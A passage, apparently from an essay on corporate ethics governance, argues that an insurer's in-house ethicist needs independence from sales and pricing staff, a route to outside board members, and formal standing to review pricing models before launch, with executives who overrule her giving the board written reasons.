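Independence is more familiar. The insurer should not tie the ethicist's bonus to sales or let the head of pricing decide whether she keeps her job. Outside board members are freer to object, as Axon's were, but they see only what the company shows them. An employee can read the pricing team's papers but risks her career by objecting. A large insurer could reasonably have both and give the employee the right to take disputes directly to the outside members.

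Standing is what the ethics staff in Ali's study most clearly lacked, and companies could give it to them fairly easily. The insurer could require the ethicist to report on any pricing model affecting more than 10,000 customers before it goes live, and require any executive who overrules her to give the board written reasons. She would not have a veto, but the executive would have to sign a statement explaining why 90,000 people should pay £120 more for staying with the company, knowing that the FCA might read it.
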